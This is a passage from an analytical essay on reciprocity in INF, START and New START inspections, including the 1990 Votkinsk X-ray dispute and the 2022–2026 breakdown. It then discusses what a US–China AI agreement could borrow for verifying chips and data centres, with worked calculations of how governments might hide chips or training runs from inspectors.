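Each government has its own v, c and δ, and inspections last only if both governments meet the condition. A government that doubts the treaty will survive also puts less weight on the future. For example, if its δ would normally be 0.9 but it sees only a 60 percent chance that inspections will continue into the next period, its effective δ is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is below the threshold of 0.6.

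The model assumes a very harsh punishment, and milder ones deter less. If the other side ended access for only two periods, a government with c = 3 and v = 5 would need a δ of at least 0.82 to cooperate. If access ended for only one period, obstruction would always be the better choice, because the government would save 3 now and lose only 2 later. The model also leaves out the military value of cheating and treats each government as a single decision-maker, although factory managers, generals and diplomats may want different things.

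### The X-ray dispute of March 1990

The dispute concerned CargoScan, a large American X-ray machine for checking missiles in railcars as they left Votkinsk. The INF Treaty allowed the machine, but it was behind schedule. Lifflander, who was working at the plant at the time, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that treaty opponents in Washington, such as Senator Jesse Helms, cited the delay as evidence that nobody could verify the treaty.

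In February 1990 the Americans declared the machine ready. Soviet officials disagreed and raised concerns about its safety, the storage of its data and the procedures for operating it jointly. Lifflander adds that they worried that its powerful X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel and that an image might reveal design details.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory. The Americans measured it and asked to scan it, but the Soviets would not move it to the machine. The two sides agreed to keep it in a building inside the American compound while their governments talked. American inspectors and Soviet guards watched it together for more than a week, and Lifflander remembers the guards laying down their weapons while people tossed a foam football around. The Soviet Defence Ministry was fining the factory for late delivery. Factory officials put the fines at $27,000 and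 asked, half-jokingly, whether the Americans would help pay.

On 9 March the Soviets announced that the railcar would leave without a scan. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American commander, declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights. He had the inspectors photograph the evidence and asked the Soviets to open the canister. They did, and the inspectors saw a missile with three stages, like the SS-25, whereas the SS-20 had two. Two more missiles left that day after manual inspection but without X-rays.

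Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Both governments then sent experts to Votkinsk. The experts spent five days on the technical problems and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without making the machine less useful. By the end of March the Americans were scanning missiles.

Harahan calls the removal of the railcar "an extremely serious action", but Lifflander recalls that the Americans classified the incident as an ambiguity, not a violation. Harahan's notes cite a February 1991 report to Congress on Soviet noncompliance, so Washington may later have judged the incident more harshly than its inspectors did at the time.

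In the model, the X-ray machine and the fines both raised c for the Soviet side. But obstruction did not end access, and Harahan mentions no American retaliation against the Soviet inspectors at Magna. The United States had good reason not to retaliate there, because if Moscow had responded by closing Votkinsk, the Americans would have lost access to a working missile factory in return for shutting the Soviets out of a plant that no longer made INF missiles. Washington's threat to retaliate in kind was therefore weak, even though the two sides had equal rights.

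Opening the canister probably helped more, because it gave the Americans much of the information they wanted from the X-ray and let the factory deliver its missile. The experts then made the X-ray less burdensome for the host. Good working relations kept the wait calm, but the inspectors and their hosts needed help from their capitals to settle the matter. Both governments were also negotiating START, and their negotiators were watching the portals closely, so either side could have worried more about losing START than about losing access to a portal.

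START did not allow X-ray imaging, according to DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*. Monitors under START measured and looked inside canisters and recorded each missile's serial number. The two governments kept these simpler checks and dropped X-ray imaging, which had caused the most trouble. The case for X-rays was also weaker by then, because the Soviet Union had destroyed its declared SS-20s.

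### Unequal use and the Thiokol plant

If reciprocity meant that each side inspected as much as it was inspected, the treaties did not meet that standard.

| Arrangement | Rights | Use |
|---|---|---|
| INF inspections, 1988–2001 | Equal quotas, more Soviet sites | 851 American, 540 by the Soviet Union and its successors |
| INF portal monitoring, 1988–2001 | One plant each | Both sides monitored |
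| START inspections, first seven years | Equal quotas, more former Soviet sites | 335 American, 243 Russian |
| START portal monitoring, 1995–2009 | Two former Soviet plants, one American plant | Only the United States monitored |

Soviet sites received more INF inspections in total, but by the State Department's count of 31 American sites and 133 Soviet ones, the average American site received about 17 inspections and the average Soviet site about 6. These averages are rough because the totals probably include portal monitoring in some form. They still suggest that the Soviet government could have regarded its inspectors as very active, while the American government could have complained that its own had too many sites to cover.

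The Thiokol plant in Promontory, Utah, is harder to reconcile with reciprocity. START gave Moscow the right to station monitors there, where Thiokol assembled the Peacekeeper, which the treaty treated as a mobile missile. Yet in December 1997 the Federation of American Scientists reported that the former Soviet side had never used the right. The United States later announced that it had stopped producing Peacekeepers, and the right lapsed a year after the announcement, on 27 April 2001.

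Russia had monitors at Magna under the INF Treaty until 31 May 2001, when INF portal monitoring ended at both Magna and Votkinsk. For the next eight and a half years, until START expired, up to 30 Americans could monitor Votkinsk while no Russians monitored an American factory.

Neither DTRA nor the Federation of American Scientists explains why Moscow did not use its right to monitor the Thiokol plant. One possible reason is that Russia was short of money in the 1990s. Russian satellites could also count deployed Peacekeepers without help from monitors, because the missiles were based in silos. Moscow may have wanted the right mainly as insurance, or to avoid signing a treaty under which only Soviet factories had foreign monitors at their gates.

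Russia continued to host American monitors at Votkinsk without equivalent monitoring in the United States, which counts against the idea that each inspection depended on a matching one. Russia's continued hosting fits better with reciprocity across the whole treaty, because Russian inspectors still visited American missile and bomber bases under START. New START dropped portal monitoring, which by then would in practice have applied only to Russia.

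### How New START inspections stopped

The coronavirus pandemic halted New START inspections before either government refused one. Both sides paused them in March 2020, according to Defense News' *US accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms control treaty* (2023). In February 2021 the two countries extended the treaty by five years, and the treaty's commission met that October. But inspections had not resumed when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

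That summer the United States announced that it intended to carry out an inspection. On 8 August Russia exempted all its sites from inspection, under a clause allowing temporary exemptions in exceptional cases. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, called the US announcement a provocation and said it "worked as the trigger" for the exemption, as quoted in JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* (2022).

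The Russian Foreign Ministry stated the Russian complaint most directly in its *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022), arguing that American terms for restarting inspections would "de facto" deprive Russia of its own right to inspect. Normal flights between the countries had stopped, American allies had closed their airspace to aircraft carrying Russian inspectors, and countries on the way had tightened their visa rules. American inspectors travelling to Russia faced no such obstacles. The ministry also cited rising coronavirus cases in the United States. It called the exemption temporary and promised to end it once the two sides had solved these problems.

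*Russia Further Pauses New START Inspections* (Bugos 2022) reports that the ministry also said Washington had attempted an inspection without prior notice. The ministry's English statement, however, complained of a lack of "prior arrangement", not a lack of notice. Ryabkov confirmed that the Americans had given notice, and short-notice inspections did not require the host's agreement each time.

American officials rejected the complaint. A State Department spokesperson said nothing was preventing Russian inspectors from travelling to the United States, according to DefenceTalk's *US says Russia not complying with last remaining nuclear treaty*. The spokesperson was answering a slightly different point, because the inspectors could have had permission to enter the country and still have had trouble getting there.

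The travel problems were probably real, but they do not explain Russia's later conduct. The treaty's commission was the obvious place to solve them, and it was due to meet in Egypt in November 2022, but Russia called the meeting off. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia first described this as a postponement, then refused to set a new date because of American words and actions over Ukraine. If Russia had mainly wanted to get its inspectors to American bases, it would have had good reason to attend.

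On 31 January 2023 the United States formally accused Russia of violating New START. The day before, Ryabkov had called it "a very possible scenario" that the treaty would expire without a replacement (Callahan and Hansler, 2023, *US says Russia is violating nuclear arms control treaty*). NATO backed the accusation three days later in the *Statement by the North Atlantic Council on the New START Treaty* (2023). On 21 February Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, and linked the decision to Western policy on Ukraine.

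### Retaliation and the loss of information

The United States then retaliated in kind, according to the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). Russia stopped sending data and notifications on 28 February 2023. The United States withheld its data update from 1 March and its notifications from 1 June, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It called these steps lawful countermeasures. Russia did not resume inspections, data exchanges or commission meetings.

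Each part of the model helps to explain why retaliation failed. If Russia could not easily reach American bases, it gained less from the treaty's inspections, so v fell. Letting American officers into nuclear bases while the United States was arming Ukraine raised c. The future counted for less because New START could not be extended again beyond February 2026. With c = 4 and v = 3.5, for example, hosting inspections would not have been worthwhile at any δ, however credible the American threat.

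But this account was easy to construct after the event, and nobody can measure these quantities. If Russia had kept hosting inspections, a supporter of the model could have said that v was higher than it looked. The order of events is more informative. When Russia refused American inspectors in August 2022, it had not inspected American sites for more than two years. The United States could not threaten to take away access that Russia was not using, so the pandemic had weakened reciprocity before the war in Ukraine tested it.

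Inspectors and escorts also had about nine years of New START inspections before the pandemic to develop working habits. The pause interrupted this work, and political leaders made the decision to refuse inspections. In late 2022 Moscow would not send its delegation to Egypt, whereas in March 1990 the two capitals had sent experts to Votkinsk to find a solution.

Russia continued to say it was observing the treaty's limits. Its last published count, for September 2022, was 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit of 1,550. The US State Department had high confidence that Russia did not exceed the limits on a large scale in 2024, but thought Russia might at times have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number.

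Satellites could not settle that question because they could not see how many warheads each missile carried. Only inspectors had been able to check this, on up to ten missiles a year. The department acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty. It also did not find that Russia's noncompliance threatened American national security. The lack of inspections therefore did real but probably limited harm, at least while Russia had reason to stay near the old limits.

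### Expiry in February 2026 and what followed

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but the offer did not include inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an agreement to keep its limits. Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of an informal deal in which both sides would avoid drastic steps for six months while they talked.

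No treaty negotiations have followed. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by Daryl Kimball, says that Donald Trump turned down Putin's offer and that his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new kind of arms control that includes China. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reports that the Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov complained in late September that talks should have started "yesterday". Peskov expected any negotiations to take a long time.

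On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Kimball points out that their three countries have discussed nuclear issues with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. As of early December 2026, American and Russian inspectors had not visited each other's nuclear bases for more than six years.

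### Other explanations

Gorbachev's reforms explain the start of inspections better than reciprocity does. The United States had offered inspections on equal terms for decades, and Moscow had usually refused. That offer changed little between the early 1980s and 1987, but the Soviet leadership and its policies changed a great deal. Gorbachev does not deserve all the credit, because Soviet military thinking about a war in Europe had begun to shift before he took power.

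Gorbachev's reforms cannot explain why inspections lasted. He left office in December 1991, before START entered into force, and Russia went on accepting inspectors under Boris Yeltsin and then Putin, including after it annexed Crimea in 2014. The United States and Russia both wanted to keep seeing the other's forces, as reciprocity would predict. But equal inspection rights did not prevent the breakdown in 2022, so they were not enough without a political interest in preserving the treaty.

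Soviet economic weakness gave Moscow a reason to limit an expensive arms race, and the United States demanded inspections as a condition. That weakness might also explain why the right at Thiokol went unused. But a poor government could have tried to avoid the expense of hosting inspections, and Votkinsk's managers certainly disliked paying fines for late missiles. Russia also continued to host inspections in the 2000s, when its finances were much stronger.

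Satellites help to explain why governments could accept inspections that covered so few places. Satellites would probably reveal a large violation, so inspectors could concentrate on details such as the number of warheads on a missile. Satellites also made inspections easier to give up, because a government without inspections still knew roughly what the other side had. They are a poor explanation for why inspections began, since both countries had relied on satellites throughout the 1970s without inspections.

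A more cynical explanation, that the two sides allowed inspections of missiles they no longer needed, fits only part of the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union's 149 SS-4s and six SS-5s dated from around 1960, but they made up only 8 percent of the missiles it destroyed. The 654 SS-20s were much newer, and about 80 percent of the missiles the United States destroyed were Pershing IIs or ground-launched cruise missiles, which it had begun to deploy only in 1983. The explanation fits START even less well, because that treaty opened bases with missiles that both countries intended to keep. At Votkinsk, the Americans spent years checking SS-25s that had just come off the production line.

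## What a US–China agreement on AI could take from these inspections

The United States and China have no agreement that lets either country inspect the other's AI data centres, where companies train and run AI models on specialised chips. But the two governments have begun to talk about the risks of AI, and researchers who want a stricter agreement have borrowed ideas from nuclear arms control, including some from the INF Treaty and START.

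### Where the talks stand

In September 2026 the United States and China held their first conversation on AI within their trade talks, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman quoted in Yicai's (第一财经) *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026) from the state news agency Xinhua. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, though the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Donald Trump prefers.

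Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules on AI there, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that the two leaders would meet again in Miami in mid-December.

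None of these commitments calls for inspections. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military pledge will work, and inspectors would have trouble checking it. At a command post, they might see an officer beside a screen but not be able to tell whether the officer had made a decision or only approved one made by the AI.

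The incident channel is more like the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow also agreed on before they had a treaty. The two governments then specified what each message must contain and when it was due. But in mid-November, public statements about the AI channel did not say who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

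*玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to Chinese state television, argues that the United States and China should agree on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to report. It also calls for a common definition of a "major risk". These proposals cover notification but would not give either country a right to check what the other reported.

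### What researchers propose to inspect

The most detailed inspection proposals come from researchers outside government. All of them start with chips, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips that few companies can make. Researchers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations the chips perform. Training produces a set of numbers called weights, which determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

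Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* can be read as an answer to how the American and Chinese governments would verify a bilateral agreement. They suggest that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure the chips stay there. Governments could start this immediately, without new technology. Each data centre would also keep a register of the work its chips had done, and a verifier would check parts of the register by rerunning that work.

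Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose inspecting three kinds of site. At data centres, inspectors would assess the facility's size and check its hardware. At chip factories, they would check how many chips the factory made and whether the chips followed any agreed design rules. At AI companies, they would interview staff, audit documents and records of model training, and possibly review code.

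In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips.

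| Proposal | What inspectors would examine | Closest precedent in INF or START |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Chips in declared data centres, and registers of their use | Counts of missiles against declarations |
| Wasil and colleagues | Data centres, chip factories and AI companies | Site inspections and portal monitoring, but none for company documents or code |
| Scher and colleagues | Chips in monitored facilities, plus suspected hidden ones | Portal monitoring, and the challenge inspections proposed in 1987 |

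Proposals for AI agreements borrow mostly general ideas from the nuclear treaties. Wasil and colleagues apply the term "national technical means" to methods such as detecting the heat from a data centre. They cite START as a model for promises to exchange data and not to interfere with satellites. Scher and Thiergart invoke "trust but verify", the Russian proverb that Reagan repeated when he signed the INF Treaty.

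Scher and colleagues list challenge inspections as one way to find chips. The precedent is the American proposal of 1987, which neither treaty adopted. An AI agreement that allowed inspections of unlisted places, with no right of refusal, would therefore go further than either nuclear treaty.

### A listed data centre on the INF timetable

To see how much the INF procedure could accomplish at a data centre, suppose a government has declared one with 50,000 H100s in 6,250 eight-chip servers, each weighing about 130 kilograms. The other side announces a visit, lands 16 hours later, waits four hours and names the site. The host then has nine hours to bring the inspectors there.

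If two workers need half an hour to disconnect a server and load it onto a lorry, emptying the building in nine hours would take about 350 pairs of workers, who would have to move more than 800 tonnes of equipment. A satellite might well photograph the queue of lorries, and movement restrictions would forbid removing equipment after the first hour.

The host would want to remove only undeclared chips, because the inspectors would notice if declared ones were missing. Hiding 5,000 undeclared chips would mean moving 625 servers, which 35 pairs of workers could do in nine hours. That would be risky but possible, especially if the host had begun when the visit was announced 20 hours earlier.

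Once inside, ten inspectors could count the servers by walking along the rows. Reading every serial number would take too long. At two minutes a server, five pairs of inspectors would need about 42 hours, and an INF inspection normally lasted 24. But they could check 300 servers at random in two hours. If one percent of the servers were not on the declared list, the chance of finding at least one would be

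1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

A label on a server does not prove which chips are inside, so inspectors would also have to open some of the servers. The process would still be roughly what START inspectors did when they compared a mobile missile's serial number with the shared database.

The software is much harder to inspect. An operator can halt a training run within minutes, save the partly trained model and resume after the inspectors leave. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes. The operator could carry them out on a pocket-sized drive, or send them over a 100-gigabit-per-second link in under three minutes, and then delete the copy on site.

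The host might not even need to interrupt the run. During training, an H100 can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 50,000 of them would reach the draft treaty's limit in

10²⁴ / (50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours

The inspectors would arrive at least 29 hours after the announcement. In that time the data centre could start and finish a forbidden run, then begin another.

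### Records the inspectors would need

The visit could establish what was in the building but very little about what had happened there the week before.

| Question | What a 24-hour visit could show | What records would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips are here? | A count and a sample of serial numbers | The declared number |
| Have any left since the last visit? | Missing serial numbers | The earlier list |
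| What are the chips doing now? | Some of it, with access to the software | Which customer ordered the work |
| Did they train a forbidden model last month? | Almost nothing | A log of each chip's activity |
| Are there other chips elsewhere? | Nothing | Production, sales and shipments |

Wasil and colleagues similarly think that data centre inspections could probably detect unauthorised training only if the chips kept logs of their activity.

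Scher and Thiergart call their version "compute accounting". The operator declares what every chip did, and the verifier checks whether enough unexplained time remains for a violation. The accounts would have to be very complete, because a hidden run would need only a small share of the chip-hours available. The invented data centre has 50,000 chips running 8,760 hours a year, or 438 million chip-hours. The next table shows how many of these a hidden run would need.

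| Size of hidden run | Chip-hours | Share of the year's total | Time if all chips took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.69 million | 0.16% | 14 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | 1.6% | 6 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | 16% | 58 days |

The operator would have to account for more than 99.8 percent of the time to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Repairs and idle periods could easily take up more than the remaining 0.2 percent, so the operator would need to prove that the chips were idle during those periods.

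Random checks would help if the operator filled the gap with false entries. If the verifier repeated 1,000 chip-hours of work chosen at random from the register, and repeating the work always exposed a false entry, the chance of detecting the hidden run would be about 80 percent. The check would take very little computing. The best argument for this approach is that a verifier can sample last month's work as easily as yesterday's, whereas an INF inspector could never see a missile that had left. The calculation is optimistic, because a large job may run on thousands of chips at once and be hard to repeat in pieces.

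The verifier also needs somewhere to repeat the work. Scher and Thiergart want a data centre that both governments trust not to leak the work, which they admit is "a tall order". Another possibility is a secure processor beside each chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor would save snapshots of the chip's memory. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, but they warned that most of the methods they described needed years of research.

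Continuous monitoring would reduce the dependence on records. The best INF precedent for it is the portal monitoring at Votkinsk rather than the short-notice visits. But portal monitoring relied on missiles having to leave through the gate, and a trained model can leave a data centre by cable.

### Privately owned and rented computing

The INF Treaty mostly listed military bases, which the two governments controlled, whereas companies own most of the large American data centres. Private ownership complicates inspection but need not prevent it. Reagan's 1988 proposal covered private plants through their government contracts, and a government could presumably make inspection a condition of a licence to buy or operate large numbers of AI chips.

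Rented computing abroad is a more serious problem. The US Commerce Department has recently tried to restrict it to stop buyers from getting round export controls by using data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule also restricts chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

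A Chinese company might rent chips in Malaysia from a Singaporean owner. If a US–China agreement listed data centres by location or owner, China would not have to declare the one housing these chips. If it listed them by user, China would have to declare a building it did not control, and Malaysia would have to admit the inspectors. The INF Treaty offers a partial solution, since Italy and four other allies agreed to let Soviet inspectors visit American missiles on their soil. But each of those missiles had one owner and stayed in place for months, while a data centre can serve hundreds of customers in one day.

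An agreement that covered only Chinese and American territory would have the same gap that left the SS-23s in Eastern Europe outside the INF Treaty. Governments could exploit that gap far more easily with computing than with missiles, because they could use computers abroad without shipping anything.

### Chips that can do lawful and unlawful work

After May 1991, an SS-20 was illegal wherever it was, and INF inspectors could check a missile by measuring it and comparing the result with a declared length. An AI chip can answer customers' questions and train a forbidden model on the same day, and it looks the same while doing either, so inspectors could not identify a forbidden training run by measuring the hardware.

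The United States and Russia faced a similar difficulty under the INF Treaty in their disputes over Russia's 9M729 missile and the American launchers in Romania. Neither dispute ended in agreement, which gives little reason for optimism about inspections that depend on judging what a machine could do.

The neutron test at SS-25 bases is a better precedent, because it relied on one physical difference between the legal missile and the illegal one. Scher and Thiergart suggest a comparable approach for chips, limiting the connections between them. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside the group and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger volume of data that groups of chips exchange when training a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

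The limit would prevent legal as well as illegal training, so only data centres that ran existing models could accept it. Inspectors would also have to make sure nobody added faster links after they left. Scher and Thiergart are less hopeful about telling what a chip is doing from its power consumption alone, because a government could deliberately make one kind of work look like another.

If the September dialogue leads to shared testing of models, governments will also want to know that a company has tested the same model it later releases. Scher and Thiergart describe hardware that could run only code approved by both sides and confirm which model it was running. They doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined government.

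### Covers over warheads and secrecy over weights

The covers used in START inspections had to protect a warhead's design without hiding extra warheads. A copy of an AI model's weights would be more valuable to a thief than a glimpse of a warhead's outline, because the copy is the finished product, while an inspector could not build a warhead from memory.

An agreement might at first let inspectors count chips without using the computers. A rule like the INF size rule would let them into the server rooms but keep them away from the engineers' screens. They could still learn how a company cools and connects its chips, which competitors would like to know.

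The Soviet Union had the right to keep and study one of the American neutron detectors. The same procedure could reassure a data centre's operator that an inspector's device did not steal data. It would be less reassuring if the device contained software or a complex chip, because a concealed function is harder to find there than in the detector's helium tube and plastic block.

Inspecting a data centre that also served military or intelligence agencies would draw the same objections that the National Reconnaissance Office raised in 1990, but exempting such sites would leave an obvious hiding place. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification "risks leaking sensitive information" and accept that risk in order to prevent superintelligence. A government that thinks the danger from superintelligence is remote will accept less risk of leaks.

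### The commercial cost

Sceptics can say that Washington and Moscow inspected weapons that earned no money, while AI is a large business. Many of those weapons were far from obsolete, but they had no commercial customers.

At the 2025 price, the 50,000 chips in the invented data centre would cost about $1.6 billion. If each rents for $2 an hour, stopping them all for a 24-hour inspection would cost

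50,000 × 2 × 24 = $2.4 million

However, inspectors can count servers without stopping them, and even $2.4 million once or twice a year is a small expense for the owner of such a site. The restrictions would cost far more than the visits. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead.

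Companies that rent out computing already record who used which chips and for how long, in order to bill customers. Inspectors could use these records as a starting point for compute accounting, although a government that controlled the company could have the records altered.

### Reciprocity between unequal parties

The Soviet Union and the United States had roughly comparable nuclear forces, so START could set equal limits. The United States and China are further apart in computing, though how far depends on the measure. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own AI chips. He said the most advanced American chip Chinese companies could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that they had ordered few. Yet Scher and colleagues estimated a year earlier that if the United States alone stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch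 up in about six months.

The two estimates are compatible, because a company can train good models on imported or rented chips even if its own country makes poor chips. Given both, neither government should assume it has the stronger bargaining position. Chinese officials may expect the gap in models to close by itself, while American officials may expect the gap in chips to widen the gap in models again.

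Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the United States has ten million H100-equivalents and China has two million.

| Rule | United States | China | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze both at current levels | 10 million | 2 million | China would be locked into second place |
| Equal ceiling of 2 million | 2 million | 2 million | The United States would switch off 80 percent |
| Cut both by half | 5 million | 1 million | The gap would remain, and both would lose |
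| Same limit on each training run | 10 million | 2 million | The United States would lose much of its lead in new models |

The INF Treaty avoided the problem by setting the limit at zero, which left both sides equal. An equal limit on training runs, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, comes closest to that solution, but the country with more chips could still run existing models for more people.

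Equal inspection quotas would have unequal effects too. If the United States listed 100 data centres and China listed 20, ten visits a year each would let American inspectors reach half the Chinese sites and Chinese inspectors only a tenth of the American ones. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors had the longer list to cover. Letting each side inspect the same share of the other's sites would solve this, but American companies would then host five times as many visits as Chinese companies.

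The deeper difficulty with reciprocal inspections is that the two countries would face different risks. The United States would risk more by hosting inspectors, because its companies have more secrets to lose. China would have more to fear from an honest list of chips. The United States restricts what China can buy, so a declaration with serial numbers could show American officials which shipments had evaded export controls. Beijing would probably want a promise that Washington would not use treaty data against Chinese buyers, and Congress would probably dislike that promise.

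Scher and Thiergart argue that export controls make verification easier, because fewer governments control large numbers of chips. But the controls also encourage China to make its own chips, as Bessent acknowledged it was doing, and foreign sales records would not include these chips. Wasil and colleagues list local manufacture as a way to evade monitoring that relies on customs data.

Inspectors might therefore want to watch Chinese and American chip factories as they once watched Votkinsk and Magna. At Votkinsk, they could ignore anything too small to contain a missile. But one person can lift a carrier of 25 silicon wafers, which may hold more than 1,000 large, uncut AI chips, so inspectors would have to follow production inside the plant, where INF inspectors were never allowed to go.

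The United States and China have no history of bilateral arms inspections, though both admit international inspectors to industrial sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States and the Soviet Union had more experience with each other when they signed the INF Treaty in 1987. Their negotiators had spent nearly two decades on nuclear arms treaties, and officers had begun to inspect military exercises in Europe.

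Scher and Thiergart hope that good verification methods could be "a catalyst for international agreements". The nuclear record gives limited support for this hope, since decades of American inspection proposals achieved little until Soviet policy changed. Prepared methods still mattered, because they let negotiators finish the INF Treaty quickly after that change. Scher and colleagues make a similar case for their draft, admitting that the political will does not exist today but wanting governments to have a text ready if it appears.

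### What a suspect-site list would contain

The AI equivalent of START's suspect sites would be buildings with enough electricity and cooling for many AI chips but no declared AI chips. Likely candidates would include cryptocurrency mines, former AI data centres, supercomputers built from other kinds of chip, and chip distributors' warehouses. Inspectors would expect to find no large group of AI chips there and could confirm this fairly quickly.

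The two governments could use electricity to decide which places belonged on the list. Including its share of the server and cooling, an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts. A hidden site with 50,000 of them would use 70 megawatts, which would be hard to conceal from satellites and the power company. One with 5,000 would use 7 megawatts, about as much as many ordinary factories. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of about this size could be used together for a large training run.

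A list of three sites a side, as in START, would therefore be useless. With a longer list, each site would be less likely to be inspected. If 2,000 buildings qualified and five hid illegal chips, 20 random visits a year would have about a 5 percent chance of reaching at least one of the five. With only 130 sites, the number of Soviet missile sites, the chance would be 57 percent. Inspectors would need good intelligence to improve on the 5 percent, and they would probably have to ask permission to visit unlisted buildings, as under START's special-access procedure.

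Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. If every new chip had a recorded owner and location, the other side would know when chips were missing, wherever they were. This resembles START's database of mobile missiles and has the same weakness that database had in 1991, when nobody could be certain how many missiles had been made before the records began.

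### Small sites and falling computing needs

Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s is low enough to deal with most small sites at current prices. On the assumptions used above, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But twenty such groups working together could do it in three months, using about $10 million worth of chips. Slow links between the groups would reduce their efficiency, so a cheater might need 40. A government could still easily afford that, and each group would use only about 22 kilowatts, too little to attract attention.

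The limit would also weaken with time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Suppose the computing needed falls by two-thirds each year. A model that now takes 50,000 chips would take about 5,600 after two years and 600 after four. In the eighth year it would take fewer than 16 and fit inside a permitted group. By contrast, the SS-25 missile's first-stage motor was as long in 2009 as in 1991, so inspectors could use the same size threshold throughout.

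Sceptics have good reason to conclude that inspections of large data centres would become less useful every year. Advocates can answer that the most powerful models may still need the largest data centres, since a company with 50,000 chips can use a better method too. Both could be right. Inspectors would have a better chance if the danger comes from the most advanced model of the day than if it comes from any model above a fixed level of ability.

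Scher and colleagues accept that limits on chips are not enough. Their draft allows governments to change the thresholds and restricts research into more efficient training. Verifying the research restrictions would mean interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. INF and START inspectors never had to find out what a scientist was working on. A researcher can test some ideas on a few permitted chips, and in a country that punishes disclosure, few people would risk telling a foreign inspector about that work.
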